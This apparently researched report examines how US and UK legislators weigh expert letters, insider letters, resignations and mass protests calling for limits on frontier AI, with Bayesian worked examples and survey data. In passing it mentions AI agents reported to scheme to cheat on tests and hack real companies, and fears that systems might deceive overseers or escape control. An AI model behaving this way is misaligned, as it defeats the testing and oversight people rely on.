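# How legislators judge public campaigns for limits on AI

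## The campaigns, the legislators and what makes a plea credible

Since 2023, scientists, employees of AI companies, campaign groups and ordinary citizens have pressed legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere to limit the development of artificial intelligence. Most of their demands concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some concern superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across most cognitive tasks, though bills and letters define it in different ways. Legislators can rarely test the claims they hear, such as the warning that a future system might escape human control, and they have little time to read about them. Their judgment therefore depends heavily on who is making the claim and who else agrees.

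### Forms of campaign and what they ask for

An expert letter is a public statement that carries weight because of its signatories' scientific or professional standing. In 2023, Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. An insider letter comes from current or former employees of AI companies, who have seen the systems and the management first-hand and often have jobs or shares to lose. In a coalition statement, groups that normally want different things jointly make one demand, and the organisers hope legislators will notice how unusual the alliance is.

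Constituent mail and protest are mass-public campaigns, whose influence depends on how many citizens march, write, sign or vote. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed four things that protesters display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). In a private briefing, which needs no crowd, a campaigner meets with a legislator or an aide, often for less than an hour, and explains the problem.

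Campaigners mix these forms. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a gathering of the campaign group PauseAI, describes a programme of sign-making, lobbying training, meetings with congressional staff and a protest. Campaigners also use letters in briefings. Leticia García Martínez, who briefed UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she presents the 2023 statement and its list of signatories early because a policy adviser from a civil society group lacks the standing to make the case alone.

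Campaigners' demands range from mild to drastic. Transparency rules would require companies to publish their safety plans or report accidents. A licensing regime would require them to get government permission before building or releasing a frontier system. PauseAI supports the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, and also wants a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI. Other campaigners want a pause of fixed length, or a ban on superintelligence. Legislators need more conviction to support the drastic demands than the mild ones. Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can still vote for a reporting rule, but to support a ban they would have to give up a great deal because of the warning.

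### How an office handles an unfamiliar claim

The Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2023; current version June 2026) allows each member of the US House of Representatives eighteen permanent employees and four additional ones, such as part-timers or paid interns. These employees answer constituents and run the district offices as well as work on legislation. The rules also forbid members to hire consultants, so an office can't hire one to find out whether AI systems might resist shutdown.

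Warnings about AI usually enter a congressional office through its junior staff. Akash, an advocate then working with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, written with hath, he ranks the posts that matter for legislation: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistant, legislative correspondent, then interns and fellows. He mostly met assistants and correspondents. By his account, the typical one was keen to learn about AI but had a hundred other priorities. The member hears only what is left after the staffer summarizes the meeting for the legislative director, and perhaps after another summary for the chief of staff.

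Some technical knowledge reaches the House through people it does not employ. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist, moved to Washington for a one-year congressional fellowship to help inform AI policy (Jones, 2024, *The US Congress is taking on AI*). Akash and hath note that an intern or fellow can have real influence if the member trusts them as the expert on a subject. Offices can also turn to committee staff, whom each party has on every committee, and to support agencies such as the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. In a 2016 survey cited in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), 81 percent of senior staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had.

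Congressional staffers' access to expertise may be improving. In *State of the Congress 2024*, Goldschmidt (2024) found that the share of senior staffers who were very satisfied with this access rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. In the same survey, 81 percent reported feeling overwhelmed by their jobs. Only 138 of the more than 2,700 people she invited completed the survey, so both figures are rough, and neither is specific to AI.

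Most legislators do not look closely at technical subjects. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024), a dissertation by a former Senate science fellow, discusses a model that Sabatier and Whiteman published in 1985. In this model, information passes from a messenger (a constituent, a lobbyist or a scientist) to committee or personal staff, then to the few legislators who specialise in the subject, and from them to the other legislators. In the last step, called cue-taking, legislators adopt the position of a trusted or better-informed colleague rather than study the subject. A campaign can therefore gain many votes by persuading a few specialists, but it can also send messages to every office without gaining any.

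In Kirshenbaum's interviews, senior staffers gave priority to party leaders and industry lobbyists over academic scientists and universities, which is discouraging for scientists who write letters. She recruited the staffers largely through her professional networks and asked about science policy in general, so I would not infer an exact ranking for AI. But I doubt that academics come first there either.

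An MP at Westminster has fewer people still. García Martínez found three to five staffers in a typical MP's office, many of them busy with constituency work. IPSA, which funds these offices, caps their staffing budgets. Its *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* gives a figure for 2026-27 of £276,540 outside the London area and £296,080 within it. *Members* (Nichols, 2026), a written answer to a parliamentary question, lists MPs' staff by type of job for 2024-25. Of the 3,901 posts, 1,023 are in research, or about three for every two MPs. More than half of all the posts are in the "executive" grades, which in IPSA's *Provisional staffing budgets for 2026-2027* cover caseworkers, communications officers and constituency support staff. An MP writing in PoliticsHome complains that judging the evidence on everything from vaping to immigration often falls to one recent graduate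 who hasn't been trained to do it.

So MPs turn to others for information. The sources that Hill Cawthorne (2024) listed for researchers include the party, the press, select committees, constituents, the parliamentary libraries and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Another article in PoliticsHome (2025) adds the colleagues whom MPs trust "in the tea room" to know a subject. Select committees can also appoint part-time specialist advisers, most of them academics. These advisers can shape an inquiry before members hear any witnesses. In *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (Kenny, Rose and colleagues, 2017), one MP says that an adviser skewed the research towards the adviser's own view.

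Kenny and colleagues made the closest study of this sorting, surveying or interviewing 157 people in and around Parliament. None of the 11 MPs who answered a question about time said they had enough to find and use research. Asked what decides whether they read or use research, respondents as a whole ranked the credibility of the source first. The 22 MPs among them ranked it third, importance to the constituency fifth and the credibility of the methods tenth. The numbers are small and the study predates the AI campaigns, but the ranking suggests that MPs care more about who is speaking, and whether their voters are affected, than about the methods behind a claim.

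### What credibility consists of

A legislator judges credibility by whether the speaker is competent to know, honest and independent of anyone who stands to gain, and whether the matter is relevant to voters. Scholars often divide these qualities differently. Kirshenbaum describes a common scheme that separates credibility (a believable source and sound technical content) from relevance and from legitimacy, which means that the information was gathered fairly and with regard to the people it affects. She also notes that researchers have never agreed on a general measure of credibility.

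Relevance belongs on the list, although it is fair to object that a warning can be true without mattering to anyone's constituents. An office with no spare time decides whether to believe a claim and whether to pursue it at almost the same time. At a gathering of legislators and AI panelists, described on Rep. Min's website, Republican Eric Burlison praised the industry and then asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. A campaigner who wants him to consider extinction risk has to compete for his attention with his interest in attracting those firms.

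Different kinds of campaign have these qualities to different degrees. Professors bring competence but may have no ties to the district. Constituents are relevant by definition, provided they are real and sincere. Offices receive large numbers of digital messages and struggle to pick out genuine sentiment, according to Ohio State University's account of congressional testimony by its political scientist Michael Neblo. Listeners are quickest to doubt a speaker's independence. One MP told Kenny and colleagues that the evidence of some committee witnesses could end with the words "he would say that, wouldn't he?"

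### Costly signals and statements against interest

That retort loses its force when speaking has hurt the speaker. A costly signal is an act that is informative because someone who did not believe the message would be unlikely to pay its price. Signing a letter costs a tenured professor a minute. Resigning from an AI company, or giving up shares in it in order to speak freely, costs a good deal more, and García Martínez tells parliamentarians about employees who were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity. (She has an interest in the story, as it helps her campaign.)

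A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker's income, employer or standing if people acted on it. Warnings from the heads of AI companies look like clear examples, since strict regulation would cost them money, but some of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez met thought the executives were talking up their product to attract investment. Either reading can be right, depending on whether the executive expects a law to follow. If the executive doesn't, the warning is close to free advertising. García Martínez responds by pointing to scientists with no company to promote, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks.

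Personal sacrifice is evidence only that a campaigner is sincere. Someone can give up a fortune for a false belief, so a legislator still has to ask whether the campaigner is in a position to know if the claim is true.

### What a signature is worth

An invented example makes the reasoning exact. A legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger from AI is real. A group of scientists then signs a warning. Suppose that they would sign with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new figure:

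$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.06}{0.24} = 0.25$$

The signature raises the legislator's estimate from 10% to 25%. Now suppose that these scientists are quick to sign things, and would have signed with probability 0.5 even if the danger were not real:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.06}{0.51} \approx 0.12$$

The same names on the same page now raise the legislator's estimate only to about 12%. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is 3 in the first calculation and 1.2 in the second.

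A costly signal works by raising this ratio. Suppose an employee would resign in protest with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it is not. Resignation is unlikely either way, but the ratio is 10, so a single resignation raises the legislator's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 53%. Refusals to sign are also evidence, though organisers publish only the signatures. In the first calculation, the scientists decline to sign with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, so a refusal should lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%.

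No legislator does this calculation, and nobody knows the true probabilities, but the calculation shows what to ask a campaigner. Whether the signatories would have signed anyway matters more than how eminent they are.

### Why a thousand names are not a thousand signals

If signatures were independent of one another, given the truth about the danger, and each had a ratio of 3, two would bring the legislator to 50%, three to 75%, and six to nearly 99%, so a letter with a thousand names would leave the legislator almost certain.

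But suppose that one organiser decides whether to circulate the letter, and that her thousand contacts sign whatever she sends them. She circulates it with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. The thousand names then arrive together or not at all, with those same probabilities. The legislator should therefore put the probability that the danger is real at 25%, the same as for one signature, because the other 999 add no evidence about the danger.

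Real letters fall between these extremes. Signatories read the same papers, work for the same few employers or take money from the same funders, and some sign because a friend did. In a profession of a hundred thousand, an organiser could find a thousand worried people whether or not the worry was sound, so the count is weak evidence unless the legislator also knows how many people the organiser asked. Names from different disciplines, countries and employers are stronger evidence than the same number from one circle, and a former sceptic's name also counts for more. This is the sensible idea behind the coalition statement, although an organiser can also recruit an odd-looking coalition by telephone.

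### Five levels of influence

Claims that a campaign "worked" can refer to very different things. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What has happened | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The legislator or the office has taken up the issue | Meetings, questions, hearings |
| Private belief | The legislator thinks the danger real or the demand sensible | Usually nothing; confidential interviews come closest |
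| Public position | The legislator has said so on the record | A speech, a vote on a motion, a name on a campaign's statement |
| Bill or amendment | Someone has put the demand into legislative text | The text and its sponsors |
| Enacted law | The text has passed and binds someone | The statute |

Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for changes in what legislators pay attention to. This is the easiest kind of change for a campaign to show and the easiest to oversell. Private beliefs are hard to judge even in person. Akash and García Martínez both remark that staffers are polite and would not tell a visitor that a meeting had wasted their time, so both looked for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague.

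Belief also leads to action less often than campaigners might expect. Many of the staffers Akash met seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to act, and were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem. He estimates that about a tenth of the offices were considering legislation of their own or a central role in someone else's. Many asked whether he had draft legislation, and at the time he didn't. At the gathering Rep. Min's office described, the Democrat Maxwell Frost was plainly convinced that AI needed guardrails, but said he had no faith that Congress would put them in place.

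Legislators can also skip levels. A member may co-sponsor a bill as a favour to a colleague without having a view on the danger, or vote for a law because the party leadership wants it. Crediting a campaign with a change at any level also requires showing that, without the campaign, the change would not have happened or would have taken a different form. A legislator who introduces a bill a month after an expert letter may have had the draft since the previous year.

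## The view that expert and insider warnings persuade legislators

People who think expert warnings persuade legislators point out that legislators have too few staff to check for themselves whether an AI system might learn to deceive its overseers. They think legislators should, and most do, judge such a warning as a patient judges a diagnosis, by asking who is speaking, whether that person has seen the evidence at first hand, and what he or she stands to lose by speaking. When the people who build a technology warn that it could get out of control, a layperson has good reason to worry before understanding any of the technical arguments.

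After more than a thousand AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026, an opinion writer in Deseret News (2026) conceded that earlier calls to slow AI had not made "the slightest difference" but hoped that the engineers "in the trenches" would be heard.

Warnings may also help without changing anyone's mind. A reader who occasionally speaks to policymakers commented on *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post by the AI blogger thezvi, that policymakers know they don't know what is important, so credible public signals give them cover to act. A legislator who is already half convinced can point to the signatories when a colleague dismisses the issue as science fiction. One blog comment is weak evidence, but it fits García Martínez's habit of showing parliamentarians a list of signatories early in a briefing.

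### The letters and their demands

Five statements have carried most of the weight in these campaigns. Their signatories asked for quite different things.

| Statement | Date | Who signed | Demand | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, among them Elon Musk and the AI scientist Stuart Russell | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model | High: an action, a threshold and a length |
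| Statement on extinction risk | 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Very low: no policy |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 22 September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | Medium: a deadline, but governments choose the lines |
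| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Scientists, former officials and celebrities, then a large public following | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Medium: an action and two conditions, but no test for inspectors |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Low: a task, but no bill, budget or trigger |

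The number of signatures on the pause letter is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put it at over 50,000 after less than two months. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), writing in *The Pause Letter* for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised it, gave "more than 30,000". The smaller figure is safer because an organiser has reason to prefer the larger one.

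The two letters of 2023 show how much the wording affects who will sign. The pause letter made a specific demand that companies pause, and said governments should impose a moratorium if they did not do so quickly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Two months later all three signed the statement on extinction risk, a single sentence of 22 words. The second list of names is more impressive to a legislator but less useful, because she could satisfy the signatories by licensing every large model, funding a research institute or giving a speech.

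### What the employees asked for in July 2026

Only employees of AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier", so it is the only one of the five letters that comes entirely from insiders. The signatories feared that AI systems would soon do much of the work of designing their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow progress across all the leading companies at once, and asked the US government to help develop these tools.

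The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause". The title of a CNN report on ABC11, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), describes the larger demand. A legislator who saw only that headline would have attributed to a thousand employees a position that many of them reject.

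The number of signatures grew by only 17 percent in the first five days. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day of publication and counted 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. A day later thezvi gave 1,224. Notebookcheck found 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison had 1,324. Reporters were still writing "more than 1,300" in September. The organisers had thus collected about six in seven of the names before the public saw the text, and Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, mention that Bloomberg had already reported employees circulating it. The total therefore mostly measures how far the organisers reached inside the companies.

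About 4 percent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, according to an estimate by Andrew Trask that Thezvi reprints. Trask divided the signatures by the headcounts on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. Thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, of whom a much larger share signed. Nobody has published how many of the other 96 percent received the letter and declined, so their silence is hard to interpret.

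Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed, and OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. Google replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI* names two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters of the campaign.

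These endorsements made the letter more newsworthy but each signature less informative. An Anthropic employee who signed a text that the chief executive had also signed risked nothing at work, and 533 of the first 1,134 signatories (47 percent) worked at Anthropic. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg complained on the day the company's chief scientist signed that the discourse of rival companies was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Only 62 people at Meta had signed by then, but a legislator should give each of those signatures more weight, at least where the employee used their real name.

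### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, which few others had done. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, a response rate of 26 percent, and interviewed 21 people. They wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer-reviewed.

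Almost none of their respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

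They signed anyway to draw attention to a more general worry, shared by all of them, that companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to hold back, and others hoped to alert regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.

A large majority of them also did not envision the apocalyptic scenario that readers found in the letter, according to Struckman and Kupiec, who give no exact count. A few did, such as James Koppel, who argued that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. The others talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the exploitation of badly paid workers who label data, and the power of a few companies. Vardi wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger" and left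 open whether doomsday was coming.

The sample is small and could be biased in either direction. Signatories with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves, in which case the paper overstates the disagreement. But the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publication, and these early signatories gave the letter its credibility. If a good share of them agreed with Vardi and Baeza-Yates, the press and the public misread the list.

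This affects the likelihood ratio from the first section, because the ratio depends on the claim being tested. A signature on the pause letter was decent evidence that the signatory thought AI was moving too fast and needed regulation, since someone content with the pace would rarely have signed. It was poor evidence that the signatory expected extinction or that they thought a six-month pause would help, because people readily signed without believing either. A legislator who counted the names as votes for a moratorium would have been wrong about most of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from.

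### What a vague text costs

Organisers know that each firm phrase loses them signatures. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In a clause-by-clause review of "Pacing the Frontier", he welcomed it as progress but objected that "address emerging risks" could mean fixing today's security failures or preventing machines from replacing humanity. He thought the signatories should have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

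Thezvi agreed that people ought to be able to say so, but he defended the published wording because "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He thought the organisers had been ambiguous on purpose and were right to be. Because the statement left out the scale of the danger and asked only for preparation, people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it.

The request was broad enough for people with different views on slowing or stopping AI development to sign it, as comments by four signatories at OpenAI show. Leo Gao compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wanted the companies to coordinate a slowdown. Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need "an indefinite ban on AI development" in the near future. Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. An employee who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised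 to fight a permanent pause.

A petition with a more specific demand may attract fewer signatures, as in this invented example. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 want a slowdown now and 800 are only uneasy. If an organiser circulates a vague text, 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second sign, which gives her 180 + 480 = 660 signatures. If she instead circulates a demand to slow down now, 50 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second sign, which gives her 100 + 16 = 116.

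A legislator considering a law to slow AI down would learn more from the short list of 116 names than from the long list of 660, though the long list looks better on a website. The share who want a slowdown now is 86 percent on the short list but only 27 percent on the long one, hardly more than the 20 percent in the company as a whole. The long list is more useful to a legislator who only wants to know whether unease is widespread, and the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" can fairly reply that this was their purpose.

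A vague letter causes problems when someone uses it to support a precise bill. According to thezvi's summary, the policy researcher Tim Fist observed that the letter neither described the interventions nor gave the kind of evidence that would convince lawmakers. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, tied the letter to a proposed "kill-switch" bill. He was entitled to do so, but the signatories had not endorsed the bill by signing the letter.

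### Resignations and public dissent

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, signed "Pacing the Frontier" while he worked at Anthropic. About six weeks later he resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, dates his resignation to Tuesday 8 September. It also reports that his post drew more than 150 million views and the attention of prominent lawmakers, though attention is the lowest of the five levels of influence.

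Coxon's resignation cost him money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic with no shares because he had been there for four months and employees receive their first shares after six. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, when they presumably already owned their shares. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, but this hardly weakens his case, since the restraint he was calling for would probably make that equity less valuable.

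Coxon can testify to less than the headlines suggest. He wrote that those who develop AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He is an excellent witness to his colleagues' beliefs, and his sacrifice counters the suspicion García Martínez met among parliamentarians that talk of extinction is advertising. He did not claim to have caught Anthropic in misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would do in future. His view on whether AI will kill everyone is an informed opinion, like that of many other researchers.

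Two senior colleagues then publicly confirmed his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, agreed that staff believe AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and admitting that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are more worried. Both men spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

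Hubinger and Marks did not back a ban in the posts that Nolan reports, though people could easily remember them as having done so. Coxon came closest to backing one. In Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper's translation of his post, he writes that avoiding a global race may require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity* calls the same step a temporary pause. In both versions, he raises the step only as a possibility. The bill that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders promoted later in the year would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A campaigner who cites the September posts in support of that bill goes beyond what the three men said.

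Employees were more outspoken in private. A dozen of them told The Irish Times about chats and dinners at several companies for *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Legislators can make little use of these accounts, because the workers are anonymous and were addressing their bosses.

In the first section's invented example, a resignation was strong evidence because the employee would resign with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.01 if it were not. That calculation works for an employee whom the legislator picked out beforehand, but reporters pick out whoever resigns. Trask counted about 26,000 employees at the three companies, so on the same assumptions about 260 of them would resign even if there were no danger, and any one of them could make the news. The legislator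 would need to know what share of employees resigned. She should be alarmed if 2,600 did, but the number alone proves little if only a handful did. Coxon's case is stronger mainly because two named colleagues in a position to know confirmed what he had said about the company.

An employee's silence gives legislators some reassurance only if the employee could criticise the company without breaking a contract. In 2024 former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the non-disclosure agreements that the company had made them sign. Such agreements matter a good deal to legislators, although a critic in CASMI's *The Open Letter* was disappointed that the former employees wrote about them when they could have warned people about bias, misinformation and loss of control.

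### Borrowed prestige and overlapping networks

Some people who sign warnings about AI are famous but have no technical standing. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, both signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Their signatures may help a campaign by showing how broad its appeal is, but they add no expertise. The same is true on a smaller scale of the list that akrolsmir copied, where recruiters and sales staff appear beside chief scientists. They are insiders because they work at the companies, but few of them will have watched a model being tested.

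An expert letter usually joins a technical warning to a political demand, and even the best-qualified signatories are authorities only on the warning. A machine learning researcher can judge how fast AI systems are improving, but may know no more than a legislator about whether the United States could verify an agreement with China, which is a question about diplomacy and intelligence. The economist Christian Catalini raised another political question when he asked why China would wait if the American companies paced themselves.

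The signatures on these warnings don't all represent separate judgments. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, signed all four of the statements from 2023 and 2025 in the table. His persistence suggests that he means it, but his fourth signature doesn't give a legislator another expert's opinion. Employees of one company may also form their judgments less independently, because they share managers, lunches and internal research. When Coxon resigned, one colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Hubinger, like Coxon, had signed the July letter, so Hubinger's September post was partly a fuller statement from an existing signatory.

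Agreement between rivals is better evidence. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such a strong consensus was a warning because the industry has so many bitter rivalries. His argument is sound for the claim that AI may advance faster than people can control it, since no company gains by inventing that claim to help its competitors. The argument is weaker for the remedy, because rules that slow every company equally keep the leaders ahead, and some critics suspect that this is why the leaders support them.

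Legislators who want to know what experts think could look at a survey, which asks researchers a set question instead of counting only those who agree with a text. In her September article, Nolan cites one that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2022, before any of these letters. The typical machine learning researcher who responded put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Surveys miss the views of people who don't reply, but the typical answer still describes the profession in a way that a list of volunteers can't.

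Another reader of thezvi's post doubts that the employees' letter will change government policy. The reader thinks such letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did to bring Altman back as chief executive. Staff can threaten to leave a company, but that threat gives them no leverage over Congress. The reader recalls that physicists who had built nuclear weapons signed a letter against them, yet never became an important political voice on the issue.

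If so, legislators receive an insider letter only as information that competes with other information. The lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI issued a joint statement on 3 September, five weeks after the employees' letter (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Their explanation of why the matter had become more urgent began with recent reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests and hacking real companies.

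## The view that legislators listen to numbers of voters

Advocates of mass-public campaigns grant that experts can show a danger to be plausible. But they argue that a legislator hears about more plausible dangers than she has time for, and chooses among them partly by how much ignoring each one would hurt her politically. In their view, only voters can show her that ignoring AI would lose her votes, and few of the scientists who sign a letter can vote in her district.

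### The price of ignoring voters

The electoral risk of ignoring a campaign depends less on how many people agree with it than on how many would change their vote over it. A hypothetical legislator won by 2,000 votes in a district where 70,000 people voted. If 49,000 of them want AI development to slow down but none would vote differently because of it, she can safely ignore them. But if 1,001 of her own supporters, less than 1.5 percent of the voters, would switch to the runner-up, she would lose her seat, because each switch takes a vote from her and gives one to her rival.

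Campaigners often show legislators polls in which large majorities want stricter rules for AI or slower development. A poll is a good answer to a legislator who thinks nobody wants such a law, but it is weak evidence that opposing the law would lose votes. Answering a poll takes little effort, and many respondents may never have thought about the question before. According to The World's *Legislating peace and security* (2020), the political scientist LaGina Gause found that Congress was more likely to act on an issue when people protested about it than when they told pollsters that they cared.

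Polls influence legislators more when a campaign can also show that people will act. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a British referendum on membership of the European Union, started with a YouGov poll that had 61 percent in favour, and also held local referendums in constituencies. It recruited 87 MPs in about a year, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The poll and the local votes don't fully explain this, because the press was sympathetic and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

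PauseAI's British branch instead takes the American sugar lobby as its model. A US legislator who had crossed the sugar industry recalled five weeks of constant phone calls from people in the district who made pumps, boxes or other parts for the industry, and from mayors whose towns depended on it. The callers' jobs were at stake, so no legislator could doubt that they would remember the issue on election day. People who fear a future AI system have to prove to legislators that they care as much.

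Expert letters and mass-public campaigns are therefore evidence of different things.

| | Expert letter | Mass-public campaign |
|---|---|---|
| What it can prove | People who know the subject think the danger is real | Some voters care enough to act, and may vote accordingly |
| What it costs a participant | A minute for most, a career for a few | A click, an hour with the legislator or a day in the street |
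| What it costs the organiser | Good contacts and careful wording | Staff, volunteers and often years of recruiting |
| What it fails to prove | That anyone will lose a seat over the issue | That the danger is real, or that people who stayed at home agree |

The last row contains the main objection to relying on voters. The size of a march is not evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control, so a legislator who simply follows the crowd may publicly support limits without believing in the danger. Campaigners can reply that her vote counts the same either way. But her belief matters more a year later, when the marches are over and industry lobbyists ask her to weaken the law.

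### Belgian politicians and a fictional march

Charles Tilly claimed that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC), but for years no one tested this on politicians. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested it on 269 politicians in Belgium: 251 members of the national and regional parliaments, 12 ministers and 6 party leaders. Interviewers visited them in their offices between March and May 2015. About 65 percent of the politicians the team contacted took part, a very high share for people this busy.

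Each politician watched two television news reports, each about a minute long, on a demonstration in Brussels. The politicians knew the reports were fictional. In every version the demonstrators wanted a quicker, clearer and more humane asylum procedure, but the researchers varied the pictures and the voiceover to make the march strong or weak on each of Tilly's four qualities. The two reports a politician saw were opposites on all four.

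After each report, the politician answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. Two were about the protest's importance (whether it was interesting, and whether the politician would mention it to colleagues), two were about agreement with the demonstrators, and two were about whether the politician would consider taking a public stance or formal action, such as asking a question in parliament. The three columns on the right give the difference in points between the strong and the weak version. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

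| Quality | Weak version | Strong version | Importance | Agreement | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, clashes with police, arrests | Calm marchers, a child on someone's shoulders | 0.03* | 0.38 | 0.12* |
| Unity | Some want asylum reform, others peace in Syria | Everyone has the same demand | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | About 500, fewer than expected | More than 5,000, more than expected | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
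| Commitment | No further protest planned | Second protest in ten days, another next week | 0.18* | 0.11* | 0.16* |

Only the protesters' numbers and unity affected all three outcomes, and in that sense they mattered most. Worthiness had the largest effect on agreement but no reliable effect on the other two outcomes. Commitment came close to having a reliable effect on how important the issue seemed, mainly because politicians were more willing to talk to colleagues about protesters who would return the following week.
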